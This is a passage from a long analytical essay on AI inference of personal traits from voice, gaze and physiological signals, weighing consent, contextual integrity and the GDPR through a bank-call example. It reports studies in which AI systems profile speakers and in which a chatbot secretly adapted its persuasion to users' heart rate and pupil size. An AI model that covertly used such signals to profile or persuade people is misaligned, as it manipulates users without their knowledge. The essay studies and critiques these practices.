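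In the age test, GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in almost all of its 40 attempts and never an adult's, apparently because it followed the script. Google's Gemini Live gave an adult age in 19 of 40. Because GPT Realtime 2 did try to answer, its errors protect callers only by accident, and a caller could still reveal their age by mentioning grandchildren.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (September 2026) tests whether a speaker's voice changes a model's decisions when it should. Qwen3.8-Omni scored reliably above the benchmark's baseline, while gpt-realtime-2.1, Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice did not. Many current voice products therefore make limited use of how people speak. Koduru and colleagues' results suggest that training partly explains this, because the model that used tone best in their test had also learned to generate speech. As developers try to make voice assistants respond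 to tone, the assistants will probably also get better at profiling people.

The newer *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) tested whether eight open models, without any special training, could separate people with dementia from healthy people. Balanced accuracy on one collection of recordings ranged from 49%, about chance, to 75%. The better results are well above anything in HearSay, but they may not be due to the voice. The tests included transcripts as well as sound, and adding sound pushed some models towards "impaired" and others towards "healthy".

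### Agents that ask follow-up questions

A determined person may be able to learn more than a single question to a single model would reveal. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Man Behind the Sound*, built a system called Gifts, in which a text-based language model directs an audio model. The text model suggests what to listen for, and the audio model makes a first inference. The text model then generates follow-up questions that the audio model can answer in a few words, and uses the answers to correct the inference. This works around audio models' tendency to invent details in long answers.

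The system uses background sounds as well as the voice to infer 12 attributes, including occupation, marital status, personality and habits. It outperformed audio models alone by 9.8% to 40.7% and text models alone by 15.5% to 23.5%.

Half of the test clips come from television dramas, which makes these results hard to apply to real people. The team chose series that premiered after September 2024 because they were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and three annotators watched each series and labelled the characters. But an actor playing a rich lawyer tries to sound like one, and the sound designer adds suitable office sounds. The system may recognise these conventions well and still misjudge a real lawyer calling from a bus. The other half came from public recordings, but the experts selected clips that indicated the attribute, which also makes the task easier than profiling an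 arbitrary call.

### Gaze as an input

Generative models may soon take eye movements as input too. *From Gaze to Data* (Abdrabou, Ozdel and colleagues, 2025) discusses systems that would change their text or images according to where a user looks and for how long. Such a system might simplify a paragraph when the reader struggles, but it could also learn which emotional appeals hold a person's attention. The paper warns that combining gaze with conversation could produce detailed profiles and make users easier to manipulate. It is a discussion paper and does not test whether a general-purpose model can infer traits from gaze.

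Manipulation of this kind might not require an explicit inference. A shopping assistant could try several versions of an offer, record which one the customer looked at longest and show more offers like it. It would never have to state that the customer was anxious or lonely, so training it to refuse questions about emotion would not prevent this.

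## How far can consent limit what is inferred?

Privacy law relies on consent because an act that would otherwise wrong someone can be acceptable if they agree to it. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) calls this "moral magic", a term he borrows from the philosopher Heidi Hurd. For example, a dinner guest would be trespassing if the host had not consented to the visit. If consent worked for incidental signals, a bank that wanted to estimate its callers' moods or illnesses would only have to ask, and anyone who minded could say no.

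### What makes consent valid

Consent is valid only if the person has the relevant information, understands it, is free to refuse, and can withdraw later. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". According to European guidance that Solove quotes, a company must at least tell people who it is, what data it wants and why, that they can withdraw, and whether it makes automated decisions. Solove objects that this leaves out how likely the processing is to harm people, which is what they most need to know.

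American companies more often post a notice and treat everyone who doesn't opt out as having agreed. Silence is poor evidence of agreement, since most people never read the notice. The European rule requires an action, such as ticking a box, but a ticked box is not much better evidence of understanding. In a study Solove cites, making people click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by only 1%.

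### What people know about their own voices

*Personal information inference from voice recordings* reports a UK survey that gives some idea of how well callers understand what they are consenting to. In June 2020, Jacob Kröger and colleagues questioned 683 people aged 18 to 69, a sample matched to the population by age and sex. Participants watched a video of under two minutes about what software can infer from a voice, then said how aware they had been of each inference and how much it would concern them if a company made it.

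Participants were least aware of the inferences that worried them most. While 48.2% had been at least somewhat aware that a voice can reveal gender and age, only 18.7% had been aware that it can reveal physical and mental health. Yet 60.8% were quite or very concerned about a company inferring their mental health, compared with 31.3% for gender and age. Expertise raised awareness only a little. Among the 120 participants with a lot of professional experience in computer science, about half had been unaware or only slightly aware of the typical inference.

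These figures are based on what people remembered knowing after the video had told them the answer. Some may have overstated their knowledge, so awareness in 2020 could have been even lower. It may have risen since.

A later survey, *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), tested people's judgment directly, but with text. It asked 240 Americans which of eight attributes, such as age or income, a language model could infer from short passages. Participants did only slightly better than chance. When told the right attribute and asked to rewrite the passage to hide it, they succeeded in 28% of cases. Hiding an attribute in speech is probably harder, because speakers can't remove their pitch the way writers can delete a revealing sentence.

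Kröger and colleagues conclude that people who aren't worried mostly lack knowledge. Some clearly did, such as the participant who assumed the data would be anonymous anyway. But another said they don't "care about side effects" if they like a technology, which could be a considered preference. The video did lower interest in using a voice assistant, from an average of 3.97 to 3.20 on a five-point scale among 151 people with at least some interest, but nobody checked whether they later behaved differently.

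### Inferences that nobody can foresee

Consent covers only what a person could know about when agreeing. The inferences a recording supports depend partly on models and labelled data that may not exist until years later, so consent given at the time of recording cannot cover all of them, however well informed the person is.

*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) makes this argument about data mining in general. It adds that clearer notices won't solve the problem, because a notice short enough to read leaves out details that matter, and a complete one would confuse even an expert. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) points out that many harms come from combining data that different organisations collected over time, so a customer might sensibly agree to each request and still regret the result.

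One objection is that people can validly agree to something open-ended. *LSM-2* (2025), a paper on a model of data from wearable sensors, used records from people who had agreed to research on "developing new health features and algorithms". That wording doesn't mention any particular illness, but a participant could understand that it was broad and accept the uncertainty.

Barocas and Nissenbaum describe how, in medical research, a review board judges whether a study's risks are reasonable before a patient signs a consent form, so the signature is not the only safeguard. A bank's customers have no such board, and the bank could treat a vague agreement as permission for almost anything.

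A company could also ask for consent again before it makes a new kind of inference. This would largely answer the argument, which works only against consent given once, when the data is collected.

### Signals that people cannot hold back

Asking for consent at the right time doesn't help if people can't share one signal without also sharing others they want to keep private. In *Privacy Considerations for a Pervasive Eye Tracking World*, Liebling and Preibusch (2014) argue that gaze creates this problem. People have little control over their brief glances or pupil size, and a camera that tracks their eyes so they can steer a menu can also capture both, so they can't use the menu and withhold the other signals.

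Wearers also cannot easily see what they are revealing. People on a video call can see their own picture, but Liebling and Preibusch expect that displaying a person's gaze on the screen would be too distracting.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows how body signals could be used without the wearer noticing. Twenty-four people wore a headset and discussed their opinions with a chatbot that argued the opposite side. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The headset looked and felt the same either way.

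Before the researchers disclosed this, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Across the whole study, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without. But the researchers removed the instructions along with the signals, so the instructions might explain some of the difference. The advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points after disclosure, but disclosure always came halfway through, so participants may have grown used to the chatbot.

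The best objection is that people don't need to control their pupils if the device can withhold the data. Liebling and Preibusch describe software from the eye-tracker maker Tobii that notifies an app only when the user's gaze enters a chosen area of the screen. A headset could use the same method to let its wearer allow gaze control of menus and refuse every other use of the data.

This would protect people from apps, but the headset's own software would still process the full signal, and the wearer would have to trust its maker. Glasses that block infrared light would stop most trackers, but also the menu. Wearers can therefore limit tracking and still use the menu only if the manufacturer provides a way to do so.

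### When refusal is expensive

Consent is free only when a person can refuse without serious loss, however well the choice is designed. Employers, banks and schools control things that people need, and they can withhold them from anyone who refuses to be recorded. In those cases, agreement may show only that the person needed the job or the account.

European rules partly reflect this argument. According to the guidance Solove quotes, employers can't rely on consent for most processing of their workers' data, because the relationship is too unequal. Under the same guidance, consent is presumed not to be free when a company makes a service conditional on data the service doesn't need.

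However, almost every bargain involves giving something up, and some people gladly trade their data for a discount. Solove takes this objection seriously and warns that if the state overrode every flawed choice, people would have few choices left to make for themselves.

A rule against demanding unnecessary data avoids most of that paternalism. A bank needs to know who is calling, but it doesn't need a depression score to accept a payment. Customers could still volunteer for the score. But companies design their own services, so they can make more data seem necessary, for example by building a "wellbeing check" into every loan.

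Refusing consent can also reveal information. Suppose the bank asks 100,000 callers, 5% of whom are depressed, to agree to a voice check. In this invented example, 90% of the healthy callers agree but only half of the depressed ones do. The refusers are then 9,500 healthy and 2,500 depressed people, so 20.8% of them are depressed, compared with 12.8% of the callers flagged by the hypothetical voice test in the opening section. The bank would learn more from a refusal than from a positive test, so a right to refuse also needs a ban on using the refusal.

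### People in the background

A microphone records everyone within range, but the company usually asks only the person using the device for consent. One adult generally can't consent for another. If a customer's partner speaks in the background of a bank call, the company doesn't have the partner's consent, however carefully it asked the customer.

The same problem arises when ordinary people make the recording. Kröger and colleagues give the example of someone recording a phone conversation and sharing it with a third party. Some voice assistants also monitor sound continuously for their activation phrase, as Nautilus' *Your Voice Gives Away Valuable Personal Information* explains, so a visitor may not know a device is listening.

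An unnamed bystander may not stay anonymous, because the bank may know who shares the customer's address. A bystander's few words will often be too short or too faint for a reliable inference. Software can also separate speakers and delete the speech of anyone who wasn't asked for consent, though it makes mistakes, as it did in the insurance study. Deleting this speech by default is still a better safeguard than consent, since a bystander who doesn't know about the recording can't object to it.

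### Predicting people who never agreed

A company may also be able to predict something that a person has refused to disclose. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". A model can learn how an observable trace relates to a hidden attribute from the few people who reveal both. If the relationship also holds for others, the company can use it to predict the attribute for anyone who leaves the trace. The more representative those few people are of everyone else, the less protection others get from refusing to disclose the attribute.

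Their example is the American retailer Target. Some customers had told the company they were pregnant by signing up for its baby registry. Analysts looked for distinctive patterns in those women's purchases, then searched for the same patterns among customers who had never mentioned a pregnancy.

Voice data works the same way. *ParaCalib* (2026), a depression detector, uses the DAIC-WOZ interviews and one other existing collection, with no newly recruited participants. Anyone can run Kintsugi's public model on a recording of someone who never contributed data to it. Sometimes even the minority whose data is used has not agreed. *AURAL* (2026), a speech model, uses public videos, podcasts and films, and its developers acknowledge that the speakers did not consent to this use. They treat the lack of consent as a reason to limit the model's release, and they kept inferences about illness, personality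 and social status out of its training examples.

The argument can seem to rule out ordinary medical practice too. Doctors diagnose patients using knowledge gained from other patients, and few people think each new patient should have been able to veto that research. A person has no obvious right to control the use of a general fact about how depressed people speak.

But besides learning the general fact, a bank must run the model on a particular customer's call, and the law could require that customer's consent for this step. Barocas and Nissenbaum therefore give a strong reason to doubt that keeping quiet about an illness will keep it private, but a weaker reason to doubt that consent can limit the inference itself.

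The argument also assumes that the volunteers resemble everyone else, and voice researchers often fail to recruit volunteers who do. A model built on unrepresentative volunteers may be wrong about people who refused, but a company confident enough to act on it can still harm them.

### Where consent works

Consent can respect people's different preferences, which a single rule for everyone can't. In *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025), a study of eye-tracking glasses and similar devices in the United States and Germany, participants were less comfortable with data that could reveal sexual preference or identity than with data about stress or alertness. They also minded less if no other person would see the data. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023) cites work in which people were more willing to share gaze data with a government health agency or for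 research. One participant in the UK voice survey liked the idea of software alerting medical services to someone in danger, which a complete ban would rule out.

Clinical and health studies come closest to meeting all four conditions. For *Adaptive data selection improves wearable prediction under low baseline performance* (2026), researchers explained the data collection and its risks before participants signed, and told them they could leave at any time without penalty. In *AdaptStress* (2026), which used fitness watches to study stress, one participant did withdraw after three weeks, leaving 16. But these studies are small, have a stated purpose and undergo ethical review, and a bank with millions of customers can't easily copy all of that.

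A bank that wants to analyse customers' voices could name the purpose when it asks for consent. Most people can understand a question like "May we estimate from your voice whether you are depressed, so that we can offer you a payment break?" If the bank later wants to use the estimate for lending, it can ask again. For the request to be honest, the bank would also have to tell customers that many of the estimates will be wrong.

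Repeated consent requests burden people, as Solove illustrates with an American law on video rentals. The law originally required consent for each disclosure of what a person had watched. Netflix wanted to make it easier for customers to share their viewing on social media, and Congress changed the law to allow one consent lasting up to two years. The change spared people many interruptions, but it also made it easier to share a film they would have preferred to keep private.

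Asking for consent every time would overwhelm people. A 2008 study that Solove cites estimated that reading privacy notices would take about 201 hours a year, and notices have grown longer since. When requests become too frequent, people click "accept" to make them disappear. In *The Consent Burden*, Corren proposes that lawmakers assess this burden before adopting a new rule. A sensible compromise would be to ask separately only about inferences that could seriously harm someone, such as those about health, and to prohibit or permit the rest by general rules.

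People could also delegate the decision to software. Earlier attempts, such as the "Do Not Track" setting in web browsers, failed partly because governments never forced companies to comply. California is trying again with a browser signal called Global Privacy Control. Solove doubts that software can weigh risks and benefits that depend so much on the situation, but accepts that it can easily refuse everything. Refusing one inference every time, such as "do not estimate my health from my voice", should be almost as easy. A phone could send that refusal automatically with each call, though it would achieve little unless the law made companies obey it.

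Solove proposes treating most privacy consent as "murky", a weak permission that a regulator can overrule. Companies that relied on it would have to obtain it without trickery, respect people's reasonable expectations, put people's interests before their own, and avoid unreasonable risks. People would keep some choice, but clicking "agree" would not excuse everything a company did. The proposal also concedes much of the case against consent, because most of the protection would come from the companies' duties.

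### What withdrawal can undo

Withdrawing consent works best before anyone has acted on an inference. It is less effective if, for example, a customer withdraws consent after a bank has scored their call for depression, sent the score to a credit insurer and refused them an overdraft.

| What already exists | What can still change |
|---|---|
| The recording, voiceprint and score at the bank | The bank can delete all three and stop scoring new calls |
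| The insurer's copy of the score | The bank can ask for deletion if it kept a record of where the score went |
| A credit rating that includes the score | Someone must recalculate the rating without it |
| The refused overdraft | The bank can reconsider, but can't undo a rent payment the customer missed |
| A model trained on the call | The developer can retrain it, but its predictions will probably barely change |

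The depression score's effect is hardest to notice in the credit rating, which may combine dozens of measurements into one number. A later lender would not be able to tell from that number that a depression score had affected it. Deleting the original score would not undo its effect on the rating.

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. When a company has to erase data, it must normally tell everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A bank could make withdrawal more effective by logging every recipient, giving each score an expiry date and forbidding recipients to pass it on, but it would have to set this up before sharing the first score.

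### "This call may be recorded"

The bank's usual announcement meets few of the conditions for valid consent to an inference. The bank tells callers about the recording but not about any analysis of their voice. "Quality and training purposes" could mean that a supervisor will review the call or that the bank will train a model on it, and few callers would think of the second. A customer who objects can hang up, but that leaves the late payment unresolved. The bank also doesn't tell callers how to withdraw consent.

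Continuing the call is therefore reasonable evidence that the customer accepts being recorded, perhaps in case of a dispute, but very weak evidence that they accept anything else. Courts may interpret consent more broadly, as in the ruling that Meta's terms authorised its use of voice data.

Voice recognition is the easiest of the three inferences to get proper consent for. The bank can ask customers whether they want to use their voice as a password, offer a PIN instead, and delete the voiceprint if they change their mind. Customers can understand the request and get an obvious benefit. But their consent would cover only recognition, so the bank could not use it to justify running other classifiers on the voiceprint.

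A request to score agitation would have to describe the score accurately. Callers expect an employee to notice when they are angry, but they don't expect software to give the employee a number that the bank then stores with their account. If the bank said it would "measure your emotions", customers would be agreeing to something the software can't do. A more honest request would say that the software estimates how agitated they sound, is often wrong, and won't affect their credit. Susser argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that disclosures like this are valuable even when consent fails. One reason is that a journalist or regulator could act on them even if no customer did.

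Consent to a depression estimate is the hardest to defend. European law would probably require it to be explicit. The person being asked owes the bank money and may fear the consequences of refusing. The request could be fair if the bank used the estimate only to offer help, did not hold a refusal against the customer, and deleted the score soon after. But a bank that wants to help could offer every late payer a payment break without analysing anyone's voice.

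## What does contextual integrity say about an inferred fact?

Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Under her theory, called contextual integrity, a flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of the social setting in which it takes place, such as medicine, banking or friendship. This explains why it can be inappropriate for a bank to know a customer's diagnosis even with the customer's consent, and why a doctor can rightly report an infectious disease even if the patient objects.

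*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) uses the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people have already let others see them. It builds on the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice". In Walzer's view, a society distributes money, medical care and public office by different rules, and it is unjust when an advantage in one sphere decides what people get in another. Similarly, a bank that cuts a customer's credit because of an illness lets a medical fact decide a financial matter.

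The 2004 article describes two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness determine what people may reveal within a setting, and norms of distribution determine where the information may go from there. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example that it is appropriate for patients to tell a doctor about their physical condition but not their salary. At a bank, the reverse is usually appropriate.

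### Five parameters and a presumption

Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2010, excerpted by Internet2) describes each norm by five parameters. They are the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). When a patient tells a doctor about a lump, the patient is the subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, the information is a symptom, and the transmission principle is that the doctor must keep it confidential.

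Consent is one transmission principle among many. Information may also pass because the recipient needs it or has paid for it, because the law compels the sender, or because both sides share the same kind of information with each other. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of a search warrant, which a judge authorises. Better consent forms would therefore not satisfy Nissenbaum. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) proposes rules for each setting on what websites may collect and whom they may share it with.

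To assess a new practice, an evaluator compares its five parameters with those of the settled norm. Any departure counts as a prima facie violation, but a defender can overcome this by showing that the new practice is morally better. Nissenbaum favours settled norms because she presumes that they reflect a compromise society has already reached between competing interests.

Judging a practice under contextual integrity requires looking at who gains and loses, at values such as fairness and freedom, and at whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting. Privacy debates often leave out these purposes. If patients fear that their records will reach employers, they may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms medicine as well as the patients. A setting's purposes can also outweigh a patient's wishes. Nissenbaum accepts the duty to report certain diseases because protecting public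 health is one of medicine's own aims.

### Who sent the diagnosis?

The theory applies to flows of information from one party to another. In the bank call, the recording passed from the customer to the bank. But a computer produced the depression score, so it is hard to say who sent it.

Suppose a bank's software infers from a caller's voice that they have depression. The bank could argue that nobody sent it this information, so no norm about flows applies. But then any company could get around a norm against asking about illness by inferring the answer. The bank could argue instead that the caller sent the information by speaking, but some people with depression don't know they have it, so they can hardly have volunteered the fact. If an outside company scores the call, that company does send something to the bank. But it would be odd if the practice became harmless as soon as the bank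 ran the same software itself.

Nissenbaum's 2019 article uses the metaphor of a food chain, in which analysts derive "higher-order" data, such as a pregnancy, from "lower-order" data, such as a shopping list. Companies commonly reason that if they obtained the shopping list legitimately, they may use whatever they infer from it as they like. Nissenbaum rejects this reasoning because it confuses what is technically possible with what is morally defensible. If the norm is that Facebook may learn users' sexual orientation only when users post it, then inferring it from their network of friends still violates the norm.

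On this view, what matters is the information the recipient ends up with. This is sensible but leaves a gap in the theory, because Nissenbaum insists that an evaluator must specify all five parameters, yet she does not name a sender for an inferred fact. In a footnote, she mentions work with colleagues on a new construct called "origin", because the type of information may no longer be enough to produce protective limits.

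She argues only that the logic of an inference cannot settle whether making it is morally acceptable. Similarly, the fact that fertiliser is harmless on a field does not justify using it in a bomb. She does not claim that the norms for an inferred fact always apply to the data beneath it, so a ban on inferring pregnancy need not restrict the sale of vitamins. Sometimes, though, concern about a product does lead to limits on its ingredients. In 2011 the US government proposed that buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate register. By analogy, a society might restrict voice recordings because of what software can derive from them.

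Contextual integrity still applies when a company invents a new name for what it infers. Nissenbaum compares "heart disease" with "rural everlasting", a label marketers made up for older, less educated people with little money who live in the countryside. Both labels are used to sort people into groups that others then treat differently. A bank that renamed its depression score a "repayment resilience index" would still need to justify treating the flagged customers differently.

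Contextual integrity is harder to apply to raw signals. Nissenbaum calls them "data primitives" and compares them to an impression in wet sand, which someone has to interpret before it becomes the footprint of an escaped prisoner. People have norms about prisoners and illnesses, but none about impressions in sand. Similarly, nobody has a settled view on who may hold a pupil diameter or the 192 numbers in a voice embedding. Nissenbaum describes a maker of smart building controls who was puzzled by designing for privacy because the system recorded only temperature, light and motion, though those readings could still reveal where people were.

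She admits that her theory struggles here, and she has no complete solution. She argues that theories based on secrecy or control only postpone the problem, because their defenders must eventually explain why some data deserve protection, and they can't do that without saying what the data mean.

### The bank call in five parameters

The table sets out the three inferences from the bank call. The norms are assumptions about what most customers would expect.

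| | Identity | Agitation | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Sender | Customer, by giving a name and account number | Customer, by tone of voice | Unclear |
| Recipient | Bank | Employee on the line | Bank |
| Type of information | Who is calling | How upset the caller sounds | A possible illness |
| Settled transmission principle | The bank needs it to protect the account | The employee notices it while talking | The customer chooses to mention it |
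| Does the software keep to the norm? | Yes, if the customer enrolled | Only if the score disappears after the call | No |

Recognising the caller is the easiest case, because customers expect a bank to check who they are. It becomes a violation if the bank identifies someone who phones for general advice on debt without giving a name. The bank receives the same information in both cases, but the second caller has not offered it and the bank does not need it.

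Storing a caller's agitation score changes the recipient, because every employee who later opens the account can read it. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about shopping, where one company recording your trolley on every visit differs from ten people each glimpsing it on different days. A caller can also hear how an employee reacts and respond to that, but can't do so with software that gives no sign of listening.

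The depression score is a prima facie violation, so the bank would have to show that scoring is better than waiting for customers to mention an illness. The bank would gain a forecast of who may stop paying. Customers might gain a payment break or lose an overdraft. In the example from the opening section, about seven in eight flags were wrong. The score would also add to the bank's power over people who already owe it money and can't see what it has concluded.

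Secret scoring probably also works against the purposes of banking. A lender wants customers in difficulty to get in touch early. If they fear that a call will expose an illness, some will put off calling while their debt grows.

The conclusion could be different if the bank used the score only to offer extra time, but the five parameters do not include what the recipient does with the information. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add "use" as a sixth. She wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds it. Inference is another good reason to add it, because two banks with identical recordings and scores can treat their customers very differently, and the original five parameters would be the same for both.

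### An insurer, a clinic and a customer who speaks up

If an insurer receives the score instead of the bank, the type of information is less surprising, because insurers often have a legitimate interest in health. But an applicant who fills in a health questionnaire knows what the insurer is asking and can correct a mistake. When the score comes from an old call about a late payment, the applicant has neither that knowledge nor a chance to correct it. The flow therefore breaks the norm's transmission principle, even though the insurer might have been entitled to ask about depression directly.

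If the caller rings a clinic and a doctor answers, the estimate is much easier to justify. Doctors have always drawn conclusions from how patients look and sound, patients expect it, and the doctor must keep the result confidential. Software that listens without the patient's knowledge is harder to defend, because the patient expects a person to be listening and can't question a hidden score. If the clinic's billing department runs the same software to predict which patients won't pay, its staff are acting as debt collectors, so the medical norm doesn't cover them.

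This also helps answer the objection that real settings overlap. A clinic is both a medical provider and a business, and many banks sell insurance. Nissenbaum identifies senders and recipients by the capacity in which they act, so an evaluator can treat the billing clerk and the doctor as different recipients. The method works less well when one employee does both jobs, or when every department uses the same customer record.

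Sometimes changing only the transmission principle is enough to make a flow of information appropriate. Suppose a customer tells the bank, "I've been depressed and need another month." The bank now knows the fact it was wrong to infer, but this doesn't violate contextual integrity, because the customer chose to reveal it for a reason connected with the loan. The bank would violate contextual integrity if it passed the fact to a marketing firm.

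### Testing the norms with surveys

Researchers can use factorial vignettes to test which information flows people accept. They write a short scenario with gaps, fill the gaps with different combinations of recipients, purposes or conditions, and ask people to rate each version. Comparing the ratings shows how much each detail matters. Nissenbaum reports that two large vignette studies she conducted with Kirsten Martin found that people take all five parameters into account. If a description leaves some of them out, people may interpret it in different ways.

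She also cites a finding about location data. People were more attuned to which flows were appropriate when the data described a place, such as a hospital, or an activity, such as shopping, than when it gave GPS coordinates, even though coordinates are more precise. If the same is true of voice data, asking customers about "a recording of your call" will reveal little about how they view a depression score inferred from it.

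*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) shows how such a survey works. Each of 300 people judged 30 vignettes about the use of chatbot conversations, which gave 9,000 judgments of how appropriate and how concerning a use was. The vignettes varied in role, purpose, content, and whether the user knew or had agreed. The researchers analysed the ratings with mixed models, which in simplified form look like this:

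rating = average + person + role + purpose + content + consent + error

The "person" term accounts for some people rating everything harshly. Without it, the analysis would treat one suspicious participant's 30 low ratings as if they came from 30 people. The researchers also tested whether the effect of consent depended on a participant's attitudes to privacy.

*Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare* is closer to the bank call. It presented 56 scenarios in which software inferred a worker's or patient's emotions, and varied the input and the purpose, such as diagnosis or preventing harm. One sample of 300 people was nationally representative of the United States, and another of 385 represented minoritised groups. The study grouped speech with text as one type of input, so its results may not show whether people react differently to software analysing their tone than to software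 analysing their words.

A separate sample is useful because an average can hide disagreement. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard marginalized voices ring out against emotion AI* describes a survey in which people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people with emotion recognition, except in a few settings such as public spaces and job interviews. A bank that relied on a population-wide average could misjudge what some customers accept, and a result from one setting may not hold in another.

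Some surveys ask about the inference separately from its use. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asked participants whether they were comfortable with a system having made an inference about them, then asked about uses of that inference, such as improving later conversations, showing advertisements, or letting outside services act on their behalf. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) asked participants whether it would surprise them if a person could make the inference from their data, and separately whether it surprised them that an app could. Questions like these could show whether bank customers object to the software, to the score, or only to how the bank uses the score.

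The UK voice survey in the previous section gives a rough idea of how much the type of information matters. The recipient was always a company, but about twice as many people were quite or very concerned about inferences about mental health as were about inferences about gender and age.

### Missing norms and unjust ones

One objection is that no norm exists yet for software that estimates depression from a phone call. Nissenbaum accepts that new devices can leave no settled practice for comparison, and in 2019 she wrote that an evaluator can then assess interests, values and purposes directly. The evaluator can still reach a verdict, but without the presumption against the new practice, so people lose some protection where the technology is newest.

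A better reply for inferred facts is that people have long had expectations about who may know of someone's depression, even though the software is new. An evaluator can compare the bank's score with those expectations, just as Nissenbaum compares Facebook's inference with the older norm that people reveal their sexual orientation themselves.

Settled norms may also be unjust, since powerful groups often had the most influence over them. Nissenbaum concedes that a theory that always sided with existing practice would be far too conservative, and hopes that the evaluation will expose bad conventions as well as protect good ones. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Contexts are Political*, think this isn't enough and propose adding field theory to her account of society. Field theory is a sociological approach in which established groups and challengers compete to shape a setting. In telephone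 banking, it would treat the banks as a group with an interest in changing the norms and far more money than any caller.

A bank might gradually expand what it infers, first flagging shouting, then storing the flags, then adding a stress score, and some years later offering a depression estimate. If customers had grown used to each step, none would depart far from what they expected. Nissenbaum would probably reply that habit alone doesn't make a norm legitimate. In her 2010 book, the expectations that privacy protects also rest on confidence that information flows support moral and political principles. That is a good answer in theory, but a regulator would find it hard to tell whether customers have accepted a practice or merely given up complaining.

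### Who decides?

Rule (2019) criticises Nissenbaum's normative arguments in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*. The bank call shows why those arguments leave room for dispute. Freedom, fairness, efficiency and security can all count in the evaluation, but she doesn't rank them. The bank might describe the call as a credit assessment, in which it looks for signs of risk, while the customer sees it as a request for help. Both descriptions are partly right, and they lead to different norms. In a court case, this flexibility would tend to help whichever side could afford more experts.

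Nissenbaum offers a partial answer by placing the burden of proof on the companies that process the data. They would have to show that their inferences meet people's expectations and do no harm, including to the "unlucky false positives and false negatives". Under that rule, the bank would lose if the evidence was unclear. It would also have to show that it did no harm to the healthy callers it flagged. A theory concerned only with secrets might overlook these callers, because the bank has learned nothing true about their health.

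Researchers have also used contextual integrity to test whether language models can tell which information flows are appropriate, and to build agents that withhold information. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) checks nine such studies against four requirements of the theory.

| Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|
| Treat privacy as appropriate flow | 1 of 9 |
| Judge flows by the norms of a social setting | 0 of 9 |
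| Specify all five parameters | 7 of 9 |
| Evaluate whether the norms are legitimate | 0 of 9 |

Most of the studies adopted the five parameters but used them for other purposes, such as preventing leaks of sensitive data or checking compliance with a law. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that statutes and survey answers are not norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy, and patients may dislike disease reporting that serves public health. The vignette studies also measure what people prefer, so they can only be a starting point for finding out which norms deserve respect.

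The criticism is fair where a study claims to measure privacy as Nissenbaum defines it, but a low score does not make the research useless. Nissenbaum herself says that people may accept some parts of her theory without the rest, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not object to borrowing the parameters for a narrower purpose, as long as researchers are clear about it. Their own proposal for settling contested norms is weak because it relies on discussion among expert groups, and their examples of such groups are academics, government representatives and industry professionals, none of whom speak for the callers.

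A language model would be a poor substitute for such a discussion. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu cite their own experiments, in which models judged the same information flow differently when the researchers reworded the question or reordered the rating scale. None of the nine studies controlled for either effect. If the bank asked a model whether its depression score was acceptable, the answer might depend on the order of the options.

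## When does the GDPR treat an inference as sensitive data?

Contextual integrity leaves room to argue about whether a bank may hold a depression score. The GDPR instead lists the legal bases for using personal data, which it defines as any information about an identified or identifiable person. Article 6 requires every use to have one of these bases. A common one is "legitimate interest", which lets a company process data without asking the person, unless that person's interests and rights outweigh the company's reasons.

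Under Article 9's stricter rule, nobody may process special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. One exception is explicit consent. Most of the others cover situations such as medical care, legal claims and research, and none covers legitimate interest, so a bank that wants to process such data about its callers will usually need their explicit consent.

### Three ways into Article 9

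A voice can fall under Article 9 as biometric data, as data concerning health, or as data revealing another listed trait, such as ethnic origin.

Article 4(14) defines biometric data as data that results from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms that person's unique identification. A voiceprint is the product of such processing, while an ordinary call recording is not. Under the GDPR's preamble, photographs likewise count as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow identification.

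Article 9 then narrows the category, because it covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. Suppose a bank turns a voice into an embedding just to score agitation. The embedding could identify the caller, so it may well meet the definition, but the bank isn't using it for that. It would probably fall outside this part of Article 9. (The EU's AI Act uses a wider definition of biometric data, which doesn't require that the data can identify anyone.)

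Article 4(15) defines data concerning health as personal data related to physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status. The preamble includes the risk of a disease, whatever the source of the data, so an estimated probability of depression easily qualifies even if no doctor was involved. A recording in which the caller mentions being in hospital also qualifies. One in which the caller talks only about a late fee is harder to classify, because inferring an illness from the sound requires software.

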